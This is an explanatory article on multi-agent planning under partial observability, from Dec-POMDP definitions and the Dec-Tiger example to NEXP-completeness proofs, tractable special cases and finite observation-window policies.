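# Decentralised Planning under Partial Observability: Its Complexity and the Use of Noisy Observation Windows

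## Decision problems in which each agent sees only part of the state

Decentralised planning under partial observability is the task of working out in advance how several decision-makers, usually called agents, should act together when each will see only part of the situation. The agents may be robots, sensors, traffic lights or computers that share a network link. They act over a series of steps in a world that changes partly by chance, and they cannot freely share what they observe. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, give the example of two robots that clear rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small bin, but a large bin takes two. Each robot reads its own battery level and imperfectly detects the bins near it, and constant radio contact would use up power and overload the office's wireless network. The planner must write a rulebook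 for each robot so that the two rulebooks work well together, and it is hard to tell by inspection whether a given pair does.

### One agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated choice by one agent that sees the state of the world. It is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, h⟩, where S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, R(s, a) is the reward for doing so, and h, the horizon, is the number of steps. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the horizon. If a problem has no last step, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite. Actions affect the state, so a choice now alters what the agent can earn later. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent that sees the state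 can therefore ignore earlier states and actions, and its policy, or rule for choosing actions, need only map the current state and step number to an action.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent no longer sees the state. The tuple becomes ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O, h, b₀⟩, where Ω is the set of possible observations, O(o | a, s′) is the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′, and b₀ is the probability distribution over the initial state. A policy can depend only on the agent's history of actions and observations, a(0), o(1), a(1), o(2), …, o(t).

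Histories lengthen at every step, and a planner who had to treat each one separately would soon run out of time. The single agent has a way round this. From its history it can compute a belief b(s), the probability of each state given everything so far, and after each action and observation it can update that belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The denominator only makes the new probabilities sum to one. The agent knows everything on the right-hand side: its old belief, the action it took, the observation it received and the model. It can keep the belief and discard the history without losing anything useful, because two histories that lead to the same belief have the same prospects from then on. A POMDP is in effect an MDP with the belief in place of the state. An agent that plans this way will sometimes give up immediate reward to take a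 measurement, because a more certain belief lets it obtain more reward later.

### Several agents

The decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) extends the POMDP to a team of agents. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) defined it in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2000, to ask how much harder planning becomes when control is split up. Its tuple is ⟨D, S, A, T, R, Ω, O, h, b₀⟩, where D is the set of agents 1 to n. An element of A is now a joint action, with one action per agent, and an element of Ω is a joint observation, of which agent i receives only its own component oᵢ. Transitions and rewards depend on the joint action, but each agent chooses its own action using only the observations it receives. With one agent, the model reduces to a POMDP.

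The agents do not observe each other's actions. They do not observe the reward either, since it could reveal the state, and anything an agent learns must be included in its observations. Agents communicate only through ordinary actions and observations, as when one marks a blackboard and another sees the mark. Planning happens centrally before the agents start, so each agent knows the others' policies but not what they have seen. A Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations always identify the state is a Dec-MDP. The usual example is a team of robots that each know their own position exactly and nothing about the others' positions.

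A local policy πᵢ maps agent i's own history to one of its actions, and a joint policy π is a tuple of local policies, one per agent. If the local policies involve no randomness, observations alone will do as the input, because an agent can work out its past actions from what it has observed and its own rule. The value of a joint policy, V(π), is the expected sum of rewards when the starting state comes from b₀ and everyone follows π. The planner can compute it backwards from the last step. Write ō for the observation histories of all agents together, and the value at state s is

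V(s, ō) = R(s, π(ō)) + Σ Pr(s′, o | s, π(ō)) · V(s′, ōo)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and joint observations o, and ōo is the old histories with the new observations appended. At the last step only the first term remains. With a finite horizon at least one deterministic joint policy is optimal, so in principle a planner could list every joint policy, compute each value and keep the best.

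All of this assumes one reward for the whole team. If each agent has its own reward function Rᵢ, the model is a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), also called a partially observable Markov game. The states, actions, transitions and observations stay the same, but a joint policy that is best for one agent may be bad for another, so "optimal" no longer has a single meaning. Theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria of very different quality, and a finite POSG is guaranteed to have one only if agents may randomise.

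Applied work sometimes mixes up the two names. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Joint Design of Low-Carbon P2P Market*, model microgrids (small local power networks with their own generation and storage) that trade electricity with one another. They call the model a Dec-POMDP, but each microgrid maximises its own profit, which makes it a POSG, so results about optimal team plans do not automatically apply to it.

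### The two-agent tiger problem

The standard small example of a Dec-POMDP is Dec-Tiger, which Nair, Tambe and colleagues adapted from a single-agent puzzle in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003). Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one and a treasure behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely at the start. At every step, each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each agent separately hears it on the left or right, with probability 0.85 of hearing it on the correct side. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and both agents hear a sound that carries no information. Neither agent can tell from the sound that this has happened, so an agent that was listening while its partner opened a door will go on as if its old evidence were still good.

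The reward goes to the team and depends on both actions:

| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| One listens, the other opens the treasure door | +9 |
| One listens, the other opens the tiger's door | −101 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |

Two agents who open the tiger's door together lose half as much as two who open different doors, so agreeing has value even when the choice is wrong. Nair and colleagues also tried a second reward table with a smaller penalty for opening the tiger's door together. The version above is the one Oliehoek and Amato print and the one most people mean by Dec-Tiger.

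With a horizon of three steps, the best joint policy has each agent listen twice, then open the opposite door if both sounds came from the same side and listen again otherwise. Its value follows from the table. The first two steps contribute −4. By the third, an agent has heard two correct sounds with probability 0.7225, two wrong ones with probability 0.0225, and one of each with probability 0.255. Both agents therefore open the treasure door with probability 0.52, one opens it while the other listens with probability 0.37, and they open different doors with probability about 0.03. Adding up all the cases gives 9.19 for the third step and 5.19 in total, compared with −6 for a team that only listens.

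Even here there are many candidate policies. Each agent has three actions and two possible observations. At horizon 2 it can have three observation histories (the empty one and two of length one), so it has 3³ = 27 local policies and the team has 27² = 729 joint policies. The team has about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies at horizon 4 and about 10⁶⁰ at horizon 6. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories, which itself grows exponentially with the horizon.

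### Why a team has no common belief

The belief removes the need for a single agent to plan for every history. It would do the same for a team if communication were free, instant and noiseless. Every agent would then know every action and observation, all of them would compute the same joint belief, and the team would be equivalent to one POMDP agent that chooses everyone's actions.

The Bayes update needs the joint action and the joint observation, so agent 1 cannot perform it without communication because it knows only its own part of each. Suppose that in Dec-Tiger both agents have listened once and agent 1 heard the tiger on the left. Agent 1 assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being behind the left door. It cannot tell whether agent 2 heard the same thing (probability 0.745, both right or both wrong) or the opposite (probability 0.255). In the second case, agent 2 assigns probability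 0.85 to the right door, and if the agents shared their observations, both would return to 0.5.

Even a correct belief about the tiger would not be enough for an agent to choose its action, because the reward also depends on what its partner does. Suppose agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left twice, so that its belief in "left" is 0.97, and it is considering opening the right door. The expected reward is about +17.9 if agent 2 is certain to open the right door too, about +5.7 if agent 2 is certain to listen, and −100 if agent 2 is certain to open the left door. Agent 1 therefore also needs to forecast agent 2's action, which depends on the sounds agent 2 has heard.

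Nair and colleagues therefore replaced the belief over states with a belief over pairs, each made up of a state and a possible observation history for the other agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, one agent then faces an ordinary, if large, POMDP. However, the new belief grows with time. In Dec-Tiger, a belief over states is always two numbers, whereas after t rounds of listening the belief over pairs covers 2 × 2ᵗ possibilities. It also depends on the other agents' policies, which the planner has yet to choose. The planner can use it to find agent 1's best response to a given policy for agent 2, and so improve one policy at a time, but this procedure can stop at a suboptimal joint policy that cannot be improved by changing only one agent's policy. Oliehoek and Amato report no known general way to compress an agent's individual history as a belief does without giving up optimality.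 Certain histories can be merged safely, but the rest must be kept separate.

### Observation windows

Since full histories are too long to plan for and teams have no common belief, system builders often settle for something cruder and feed each agent a short, fixed stretch of recent data. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, give the formal version for one agent, and it extends to a team by adding an index. The past part of agent i's observation window at step t is

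wᵢ(t) = (oᵢ(t−m+1), aᵢ(t−m+1), …, aᵢ(t−1), oᵢ(t))

which holds the last m observations, the current one included, and the m−1 actions between them. Early on, when fewer than m observations exist, the window holds all there are. The forecast part is

fᵢ(t) = (x̂ᵢ(t+1), …, x̂ᵢ(t+K))

where x̂ᵢ(t+k) is the forecast, available to agent i at step t, of some quantity x at step t+k. In practice x is mostly an exogenous variable, one that the agents' actions do not influence, such as sunshine or electricity demand. The whole window is the pair of wᵢ(t) and fᵢ(t), and either part may be empty. A finite-window policy maps the window to an action and ignores everything older. (Strictly, a forecast is one more component of the current observation, and the separate symbol just keeps information about the future apart from information about the past.) The windows that Ren and colleagues give their microgrids,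 for instance, run from one hour back to six hours ahead, so that m = 2 and K = 6.

A window is not the state, and there are three separate reasons why.

A window omits old events. In Dec-Tiger, take an agent that has only listened and has heard left, left, right. Its full history puts the tiger on the left with probability 0.85. A window with m = 2 contains one sound from each side and gives 0.5, and a window with m = 1 gives 0.15, which points to the wrong door. Computing a belief from a window requires assuming a distribution over states at the point where the window begins. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, use the initial distribution. If both agents in the three-step problem used only the latest sound to choose a door at the last step, the expected reward of that step would drop from +9.19 to about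 −12.2, and they would do better to go on listening. With m = 2 they lose nothing, because each has heard only two sounds by then. In longer problems, Jordan and Kamgarpour point out, the relevant information may lie arbitrarily far back without further assumptions.

Each agent's observations contain noise. Each sound in Dec-Tiger is wrong 15 per cent of the time, and Ren and colleagues add random errors to what their simulated microgrids observe. A longer history can average out some of this noise. In Dec-Tiger, one sound lets an agent locate the tiger with probability 0.85, and a second matching sound raises this to 0.97. A longer history helps in this way only while the hidden quantity stays fixed or changes in a way the agent can model.

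The window also carries no direct information about what the other agents know. This is true even if m covers the entire history and every sensor measures its own surroundings perfectly, since the window is still only one agent's view. Two agents with different windows can hold inconsistent beliefs and act on them at the same time. A longer window helps with the first two problems but does not by itself solve this one, which does not arise in the single-agent theory.

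### The complexity classes

Theorists measure how hard it is to find the best joint policy by turning planning into a yes-or-no question. They ask whether there is a joint policy whose value reaches a given threshold, and which complexity class that question belongs to.

- P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input.
- NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one quickly.
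- PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can guess and check in exponential time.

Each class contains the one before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, so no problem in the class is harder.

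Mathematicians have proved that P differs from NEXP, so NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. They have not proved that P differs from NP or from PSPACE, though nearly everyone in the field assumes both. *Collaborative Agents*, a 2022 textbook chapter on Dec-POMDPs, notes this contrast. NEXP-complete problems probably take doubly exponential time in the worst case, but this relies on the further assumption that some NEXP problems need more than exponential time.

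Recent results on related problems have not settled these questions. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes it as a long-standing "warmup" for the main problem (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). P versus NP is still open, and an Oxford researcher quoted by 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese news report, expects it to need new mathematical methods. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, mentions that OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis held that a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas takes exponential time, and hardness results that rely on it now need a different justification.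 P could still differ from NP, since an algorithm can be faster than exponential time and still be far from polynomial.

Solving a finite-horizon MDP is P-complete, and solving a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete. POMDPs therefore have no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ PSPACE, which is unproved. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete even for two agents, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm whether or not P = NP.

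## Proofs that optimal decentralised planning is intractable

Planning by brute force means going through a list of every deterministic joint policy. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) gives a formula for the length of that list. An agent with o possible observations has (oʰ − 1)/(o − 1) observation histories over h steps, and it needs an action for each one. A team of n agents with a actions apiece therefore has

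a^(n(oʰ − 1)/(o − 1))

joint policies. In Dec-Tiger a = 3, o = 2 and n = 2, so the exponent is 2(2ʰ − 1).

| Horizon | Joint policies in Dec-Tiger | Time to check them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 729 | under a microsecond |
| 3 | 4,782,969 | 5 milliseconds |
| 4 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 days |
| 5 | about 4 × 10²⁹ | 12 trillion years |
| 10 | about 10⁹⁷⁶ | about 10⁹⁶⁰ years |

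Each extra step squares the number of joint policies and then multiplies it by nine. If the agents are interchangeable, a planner can record only how many of them take each action, not which ones. This reduces the size of the model, and the computation needed to evaluate one policy, from exponential to polynomial in the number of agents. But according to *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, counting agents this way makes the number of policies grow even faster.

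A large number of possible policies does not prove that a problem is hard. An MDP with ten states, three actions and ten steps has 3¹⁰⁰ policies, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, yet a laptop solves it instantly. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and chooses the best action for each state separately, because that choice does not depend on what the agent would do in other states at that step. If K bounds the numbers of states, actions and steps, the work grows only as K⁴, as *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) notes. Showing that teams have no such shortcut requires a proof that covers every possible algorithm.

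Bernstein and colleagues proved that decentralised planning is NEXP-complete for both Dec-POMDPs and Dec-MDPs, with any fixed number of agents from two upwards and any horizon shorter than the number of states. To do this, they had to show that the problem is in NEXP and that every other problem in NEXP can be translated into it.

### Membership in NEXP

A joint policy is a table with one row for each agent and each observation history. If the horizon is shorter than the number of states, no history is longer than the problem description, so the table has at most exponentially many rows. A nondeterministic machine can guess the table in exponential time. To check the guess, the machine treats the team as a single agent that receives the joint observations and follows the guessed policy. It computes the belief after each of the exponentially many observation sequences and adds up the expected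 rewards, which also takes exponential time.

The theorem needs the condition on the horizon because a number can be exponentially larger than the length of its written form. A horizon of 1,000,000,000 takes ten digits to write, but an agent with two possible observations would have more than 2^999,999,999 histories over that many steps. Without the condition, the problem is still NEXP-hard, but the guessed table may be too long to write down in exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues left the exact complexity of that case open, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) still states the theorem with the same condition.

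### The tiling reduction

To prove that decentralised planning is NEXP-hard, it is enough to translate one known NEXP-complete problem into it. Bernstein and colleagues used tiling. The input is a board size n, a set of tile types, and two lists of permitted pairs, one for tiles side by side and one for tiles one above the other. The problem is to decide whether the n × n board has a tiling in which every neighbouring pair is on the relevant list and the corner cell (0, 0) holds tile type 0.

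Tiling is hard because the input gives the board's side length n in binary. A board with 2³⁰ cells on a side takes 31 binary digits to specify and has about 10¹⁸ cells. The translated planning problem must stay about as short as the input, so it cannot contain the board. Bernstein and colleagues therefore have the environment test whether two agents have agreed on a tiling by asking each of them about one cell, like an examiner questioning two candidates in separate rooms.

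1. **Select.** For each candidate, the examiner picks one bit position at random in the address the candidate is about to receive, and picks the value of that bit. The examiner remembers only these two bits.
2. **Generate.** Each candidate receives the address of a random cell, one bit per step. The examiner forgets every bit except the two from the first phase.
3. **Query.** Each candidate names a tile for its cell.
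4. **Echo.** Each candidate repeats its address bit by bit. The examiner compares the one remembered bit and works out from the two streams whether the cells are the same, adjacent or apart.
5. **Test.** If the cells are the same, the tiles must match. If the cells are neighbours, the tiles must be a permitted pair. If both cells are (0, 0), both tiles must be type 0. In all other cases any answer will do.

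Each breach gives a reward of −1, and no reward is positive. The planning question is whether the team can achieve an expected total reward of 0. The examination takes 4 log₂ n + 4 steps, which is 12 for a 4 × 4 board and 124 for the board with 10¹⁸ cells.

The examiner can't store a full address, because a Dec-MDP lists all its states and storing one address would take n² different values. It relies instead on the candidates to remember their addresses and echo them. Comparing the two streams takes very little memory, because adding 1 to a binary number turns the ones at its end into zeros, turns the next zero into a one and leaves the rest unchanged. A small finite-state machine can check for this pattern by reading both addresses from the lowest bit.

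If a consistent tiling exists, the candidates can memorise it beforehand, answer from it, echo truthfully and score exactly 0. The question is only whether such a policy exists, so it does not matter how long they would take to find the tiling or where they would store it.

The other direction is harder to prove. Suppose some joint policy has an expected total reward of 0. No reward is positive, so the policy must have zero probability of incurring a penalty, and three things follow.

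The echo must be truthful. A candidate cannot tell which of its bits the examiner kept, so a lie about any bit risks a penalty.

The answers must also come from a single tiling. Each candidate sees the bit that the examiner kept from the other candidate's address, because the Dec-MDP condition requires the agents' combined observations to identify the state. If this bit agrees with the candidate's own address, its partner may have the same cell, and the question is called "dangerous". Suppose the two candidates would answer dangerous questions about the same cell with different tiles. Those questions can be asked together, in which case the echo shows that the cells are the same and the team is penalised. Both candidates must therefore give the same answer to every dangerous question about a cell, and those answers assign one tile to each cell of the board.

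Finally, the tiling must obey the rules. Horizontal neighbours have the same row number and vertical neighbours have the same column number, so neighbours share at least one address bit. When the examiner keeps shared bits, both candidates face a dangerous question at once and answer from the common tiling. If a neighbouring pair broke a rule, the test would sometimes catch it. A joint policy worth 0 therefore exists exactly when a consistent tiling does, and a fast algorithm for planning in Dec-MDPs would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NEXP.

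Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, points out that the proof fails if one candidate sees both addresses. Suppose the only permitted side-by-side pair is white then black. No row of four cells can obey this rule, because nothing may follow a black tile. Yet a candidate who sees both addresses can always say "white" for the left cell and "black" for the right one, and never be penalised.

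Each agent observes its share of the state exactly, and the two shares together make up the whole state, so sensor noise plays no part in these proofs. The difficulty comes entirely from the agents having different information, which a longer window of an agent's own observations does not fix.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* gives a shorter construction without the echo. The process chooses whether to send both agents the same cell or two neighbouring cells and records the choice in its state, but neither agent can tell which it chose. Because the state is hidden even from the two agents together, the proof covers Dec-POMDPs but not Dec-MDPs.

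### Why a second agent makes such a difference

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that single-agent planning is P-complete for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. A POMDP planner can explore the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, find the best action on that branch, and reuse the memory for the next. This takes exponential time but little memory. It works because the choice after one history does not constrain the choice after another.

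For a team, the best action on one branch depends on many other branches. Agent 1 must take the same action whether agent 2 heard the tiger on the left or on the right, because agent 1 cannot tell the two cases apart. Those branches depend on still others through agent 2's histories, so the planner can no longer solve one branch and discard it before moving to the next. The only general method known is, in effect, to write down a whole joint policy and check it.

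The same jump from PSPACE to NEXP was already known from interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time and a source of random numbers questions provers of unlimited power, who try to convince it that some statement is true. With one prover, the method works for exactly the problems in PSPACE. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* proved that with two provers who cannot talk to each other, it works for exactly the problems in NEXP. Adding a third prover does not enlarge the class, just as the planning theorem gives the same class for three agents as for two. Provers correspond to agents, questions to observations, answers to actions and the provers' strategies to local policies. The correspondence is not exact, because a verifier can keep a full transcript, whereas an environment with polynomially many states can store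 only a logarithmic number of bits, a limit that the echo phase makes up for.

In practice, this means nobody can convert a team problem into a POMDP of similar size and hand it to a single-agent solver. A polynomial-time conversion would put every NEXP problem in PSPACE, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that PSPACE, EXP (the problems solvable in exponential time) and NEXP would then be equal. Exact conversions exist, but the POMDPs they produce grow exponentially.

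"Provably intractable" here means intractable for deterministic algorithms, because the proof that P differs from NEXP doesn't rule out randomised ones. Babai and colleagues noted that nobody had ruled out fast randomised algorithms for NEXP problems, though hardly anyone expects them to exist.

### Near-optimal plans and infinite horizons

The tiling reduction shows little about how hard it is to find a nearly optimal plan, which a system builder might reasonably accept instead of the best one. Two agents who ignore their addresses and always name tile type 0 incur a penalty only if their cells are neighbours, which happens with probability of about 2/n². On the board with 10¹⁸ cells, their expected loss is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, even if no consistent tiling exists. The theorem shows that it is hard to distinguish an expected loss of 0 from one this close to 0, but the difference is too small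 to matter in running a warehouse.

Two-prover proofs are better suited to the question because they leave a wide gap between true and false statements. Honest provers almost always convince the verifier of a true statement, while no provers can convince it of a false one with more than a tiny probability. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein modelled agent teams as multi-prover protocols in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) and concluded that approximation does not lower the complexity bounds. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, report the result as showing that approximate planning for Dec-MDPs stays NEXP-complete. So accepting an approximate plan does not help in general, and a planner who wants guarantees must make assumptions about the problem.

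With an infinite horizon, the exact question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every input. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for POMDPs, and the result also holds for Dec-POMDPs, which include POMDPs as a special case. Bernstein and colleagues extended it to Dec-MDPs by adding a second agent that sees the state but whose actions have no effect.

Discounting does not remove the undecidability, but it makes approximation possible. Rewards after step h can add up to at most γʰR/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward in absolute size, so a planner can stop at step h and bound the error. With γ = 0.95, reducing this bound to 1 per cent of the largest possible total takes 90 steps. An agent with two observations has about 10²⁷ histories over 90 steps, so even the finite problem is far too large to solve.

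### Competing teams

Planning is harder still against an opposing team. Goldsmith and Mundhenk considered two teams of equal size and asked whether the first has a joint policy that gives each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. When each team has at least two members and the horizon equals the length of the problem description, this question is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a NEXP machine can solve with an oracle that answers any NP question in one step. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether there is a tiling whose bottom row is never the top row of a valid tiling. The first team must know such a tiling, and the second team wins by finding a valid tiling whose top row matches the first team's bottom row.

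Their hardness proof needs two agents on each team, because a single agent would know every address it had received and could fake its answers. They left open the complexity of one-against-one play. Allen tried to settle this question but proved a related result instead. If the first team has to do well only against opponents who also expect a positive reward, the problem is NEXP^NP-complete for teams of any size, including one against one.

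Agents with separate rewards may not be trying to defeat one another, as with the microgrids that trade electricity. The natural problem for them is finding a Nash equilibrium, which is hard even in a one-shot, two-player game with no hidden information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists that problem as complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known polynomial-time method.

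### Restrictions that help and restrictions that do not

Since the general problem is intractable, researchers have looked for easier special cases. Goldman and Zilberstein studied agents that are largely independent of each other. In their main example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own position exactly but cannot see the other. One robot's moves do not affect where the other ends up or what it observes, so transitions and observations are independent. The robots interact only through the shared reward for meeting.

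In a Dec-MDP of this kind, an agent can ignore its history, because its current position fully describes its own state and its past positions give no information about the other robot. A local policy then needs only one row for each position and time step, so its size is polynomial and a nondeterministic machine can guess and check it in polynomial time. The problem is therefore NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete. Its NP-hardness follows from an older result of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, which shows that even a one-shot decision by two separated agents is NP-hard.

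Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, tried relaxing these assumptions slightly and found that the complexity usually went straight back up.

| Restriction on the team problem | Worst case |
|---|---|
| The agents only have to reach a goal state | NEXP-complete |
| Each agent has its own part of the reward, but transitions or observations interact | NEXP-complete |
| Agents affect each other only through a specified set of events | NEXP-complete |
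| Agents affect only which actions the others have available | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, and a shared reward | NP-complete |
| The same, with a single goal state and equal action costs | P-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions, observations and rewards | P-complete |

Somewhat surprisingly, separating the rewards reduces the complexity much less than separating the transitions and observations does. If one agent's actions can change what another agent sees or where it ends up, the agents can still be examined as in the tiling proof, with penalties imposed through the state. In the event-based model, for instance, one agent's action can put the other in a state where only bad rewards remain, which reproduces a joint penalty even though each reward depends on one agent alone. For the problem to be NEXP-complete, the number of such links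 must grow in proportion to the number of states. If it grows only logarithmically, Allen and Zilberstein class the problem as NP-hard.

In the P-complete cases, the robots have almost no need to coordinate. With one meeting point and equal costs, each robot takes its quickest route there. With several possible meeting points, a robot that has had bad luck on the way to one might do better to switch to another, but cannot tell its partner. Goldman and Zilberstein showed that the problem stays P-complete as long as a robot never gains by switching.

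They left open the case in which transitions and observations are independent but the agents' combined observations do not reveal the state, as with robots on terrain that neither can sense. They conjectured that agents would then need their full histories. They also found that allowing messages did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied, except when messages are free and the agents share everything at every step, which turns a Dec-MDP into an ordinary MDP.

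### Searching for the best windowed policy

In the tiling examination, a cell's address on the board with 10¹⁸ cells has 60 bits, and the agent receives one bit per step. An agent that remembers only its last five observations cannot know which cell it has to tile. A short window therefore rules out the policies that made the general problem hard, and the search for the best remaining policy is easier.

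Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that with the shortest window, where every agent must choose its action from its latest observation alone, deciding whether a good enough joint policy exists is NP-complete for any fixed number of two or more agents. The problem is in NP because a joint policy fits in a table no larger than the problem description and takes polynomial time to evaluate.

The same argument works for any constant m, using a new model whose state consists of the old state, every agent's current window and the step number. A windowed policy in the old model is a policy in the new one that uses only the latest observation. The new model is larger by a factor that is exponential in m and in the number of agents, but polynomial if both are constant. A window of K forecasts multiplies the number of rows in the table by the number of different forecasts the agent could receive, so the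 result also holds for constant K as long as each forecast takes one of a limited number of values.

The problem remains NP-hard because even the single-agent version is NP-hard, as Mundhenk and others showed. Take a logical formula made up of clauses, each a short list of conditions of which at least one must hold. The environment picks a clause, and the agent, which observes nothing, assigns true or false to each variable in turn. It is penalised if its values don't satisfy that clause. It can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if one assignment satisfies every clause, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem. A window doesn't help this agent, since there is nothing to observe. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, classify these "blind" problems as NP-complete. They prove the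 same for a single agent with a clock and a fixed number of memory states, so the complexity is the same whether the agent keeps recent observations or some other summary of fixed size.

The search is simpler if the policy may depend on the step number. Each row of the table then comes up at most once in a run, so the expected reward is linear in that row's probabilities, and some single action is always at least as good as a random mixture. Without the step number, the same row can come up many times, and an agent may do better by randomising.

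In Dec-Tiger, a short observation window greatly reduces the number of joint policies. At horizon 10, a policy that uses the last two sounds and the step number needs one row for the first step, two for the second and four for each of the other eight. That makes 35 rows per agent and 3⁷⁰ joint policies, or about 2.5 × 10³³, compared with about 10⁹⁷⁶ for full histories. If the window also records the agent's own action between the two sounds, each agent's table grows to 99 rows and the number of joint policies to more than 10⁹⁴. Evaluating one policy also takes less computation. With the two-sound window, the planner tracks the probabilities of at most 32 combinations of tiger position and windows at each step, whereas with full histories there are 524,288 combinations by the last step.

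Even 2.5 × 10³³ policies would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ years to check at a billion per second, so a planner still needs a better method than exhaustive search. An easier search also doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the three-step Dec-Tiger problem, agents with a window of one sound could expect to lose by opening a door. The value lost by using a window depends on how quickly old observations stop mattering. Under suitable conditions on the observations, a single agent can plan near-optimally in quasi-polynomial time.

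### Worst cases and typical cases

All these theorems concern the worst case, and the proof relies on unusual instances in which agents receive secret addresses one bit at a time and must repeat them back to be checked. Robots do not normally face such tasks, so an algorithm could fail on all these instances and still work well on warehouses and power networks.

Some hardness proofs depend on events so unlikely that a practical planner would ignore them. Bovy and colleagues show, for example, that exact planning for one agent stays PSPACE-hard even if the agent sees the true state with probability one half at every step. Their proof relies on the run in which the agent never sees the state, which has a probability of about one in a million over 20 steps. The penalties in the tiling proof are rarer still. Complexity also depends on the horizon. Goldman and Zilberstein note that it can fall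 to NP if the horizon is much shorter than the number of states, because the table of histories then stays small. This may apply to a controller that plans only a few steps ahead.

This objection does not apply to the approximation result, however, which does not depend on tiny differences in value. Experience with early solvers did not support the objection either. Allen (2009), in *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments*, judged worst-case complexity to be a reliable guide to practical difficulty, because most truly decentralised problems had been too hard for every algorithm with a guarantee. Solvers have improved since then, but the policy counts for Dec-Tiger, which has two states and was not designed to be hard, suggest why even small problems were difficult for early solvers.

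Allen also developed a measure to separate easier instances from harder ones. Called the influence gap, it compares how strongly the different agents affect the shared system. In tests with an exact dynamic programming algorithm, problems tended to get easier as the gap grew. This makes sense because a problem in which one agent has nearly all the influence is close to a single-agent problem. The measure also predicted difficulty for approximate algorithms and helped set their parameters.

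## Guarantees for acting on a window of past observations

Restricting an agent to a short window of past observations makes planning easier, but the agent may collect less reward. The loss is the expected total reward of the best full-history policy minus that of the windowed policy. For a single agent, theorists can bound this loss if the environment meets certain conditions. Teams need further conditions because their members hold different windows.

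### Windows as states

A POMDP becomes an MDP if the state is the agent's full history, but the number of histories then grows without limit. In *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, Kara and Yüksel (2021) instead define the state as the agent's belief just before the window began, together with the window itself. The agent can compute its current belief from these two parts, so it loses no information it needs. Kara and Yüksel then replace the old belief with the same distribution over states at every step. Only the window still varies, and there are finitely many windows. With O possible observations and A actions, there are Oᵐ·Aᵐ⁻¹ windows of full length m, which gives 12 for m = 2 and 72 for m = 3 in the single-agent tiger problem.

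Jordan and Kamgarpour call the resulting finite model the superstate MDP. To find how it moves, the planner starts from the fixed distribution and applies Bayes' rule to everything in window w, which gives a belief b(s | w). The probability that observation o follows window w and action a is then

Pr(o | w, a) = Σₛ Σₛ′ b(s | w) · T(s′ | s, a) · O(o | s′)

The next window drops the oldest observation and action and adds a and o. Dynamic programming solves this MDP as it would any other.

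The superstate MDP can be badly wrong. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem has heard four rights and then two lefts. With m = 2, its window contains only the two lefts. Starting from even odds, the superstate MDP puts the tiger on the left with probability 0.97 and predicts another "left" with probability 0.83. The full history has two more rights than lefts, so the true probability of another "left" is 0.17. A policy that is optimal in the superstate MDP may therefore do poorly in the real problem. It may not even be the best windowed policy, which is NP-hard to find. It is a good policy if what happened before the window has little effect on the current belief.

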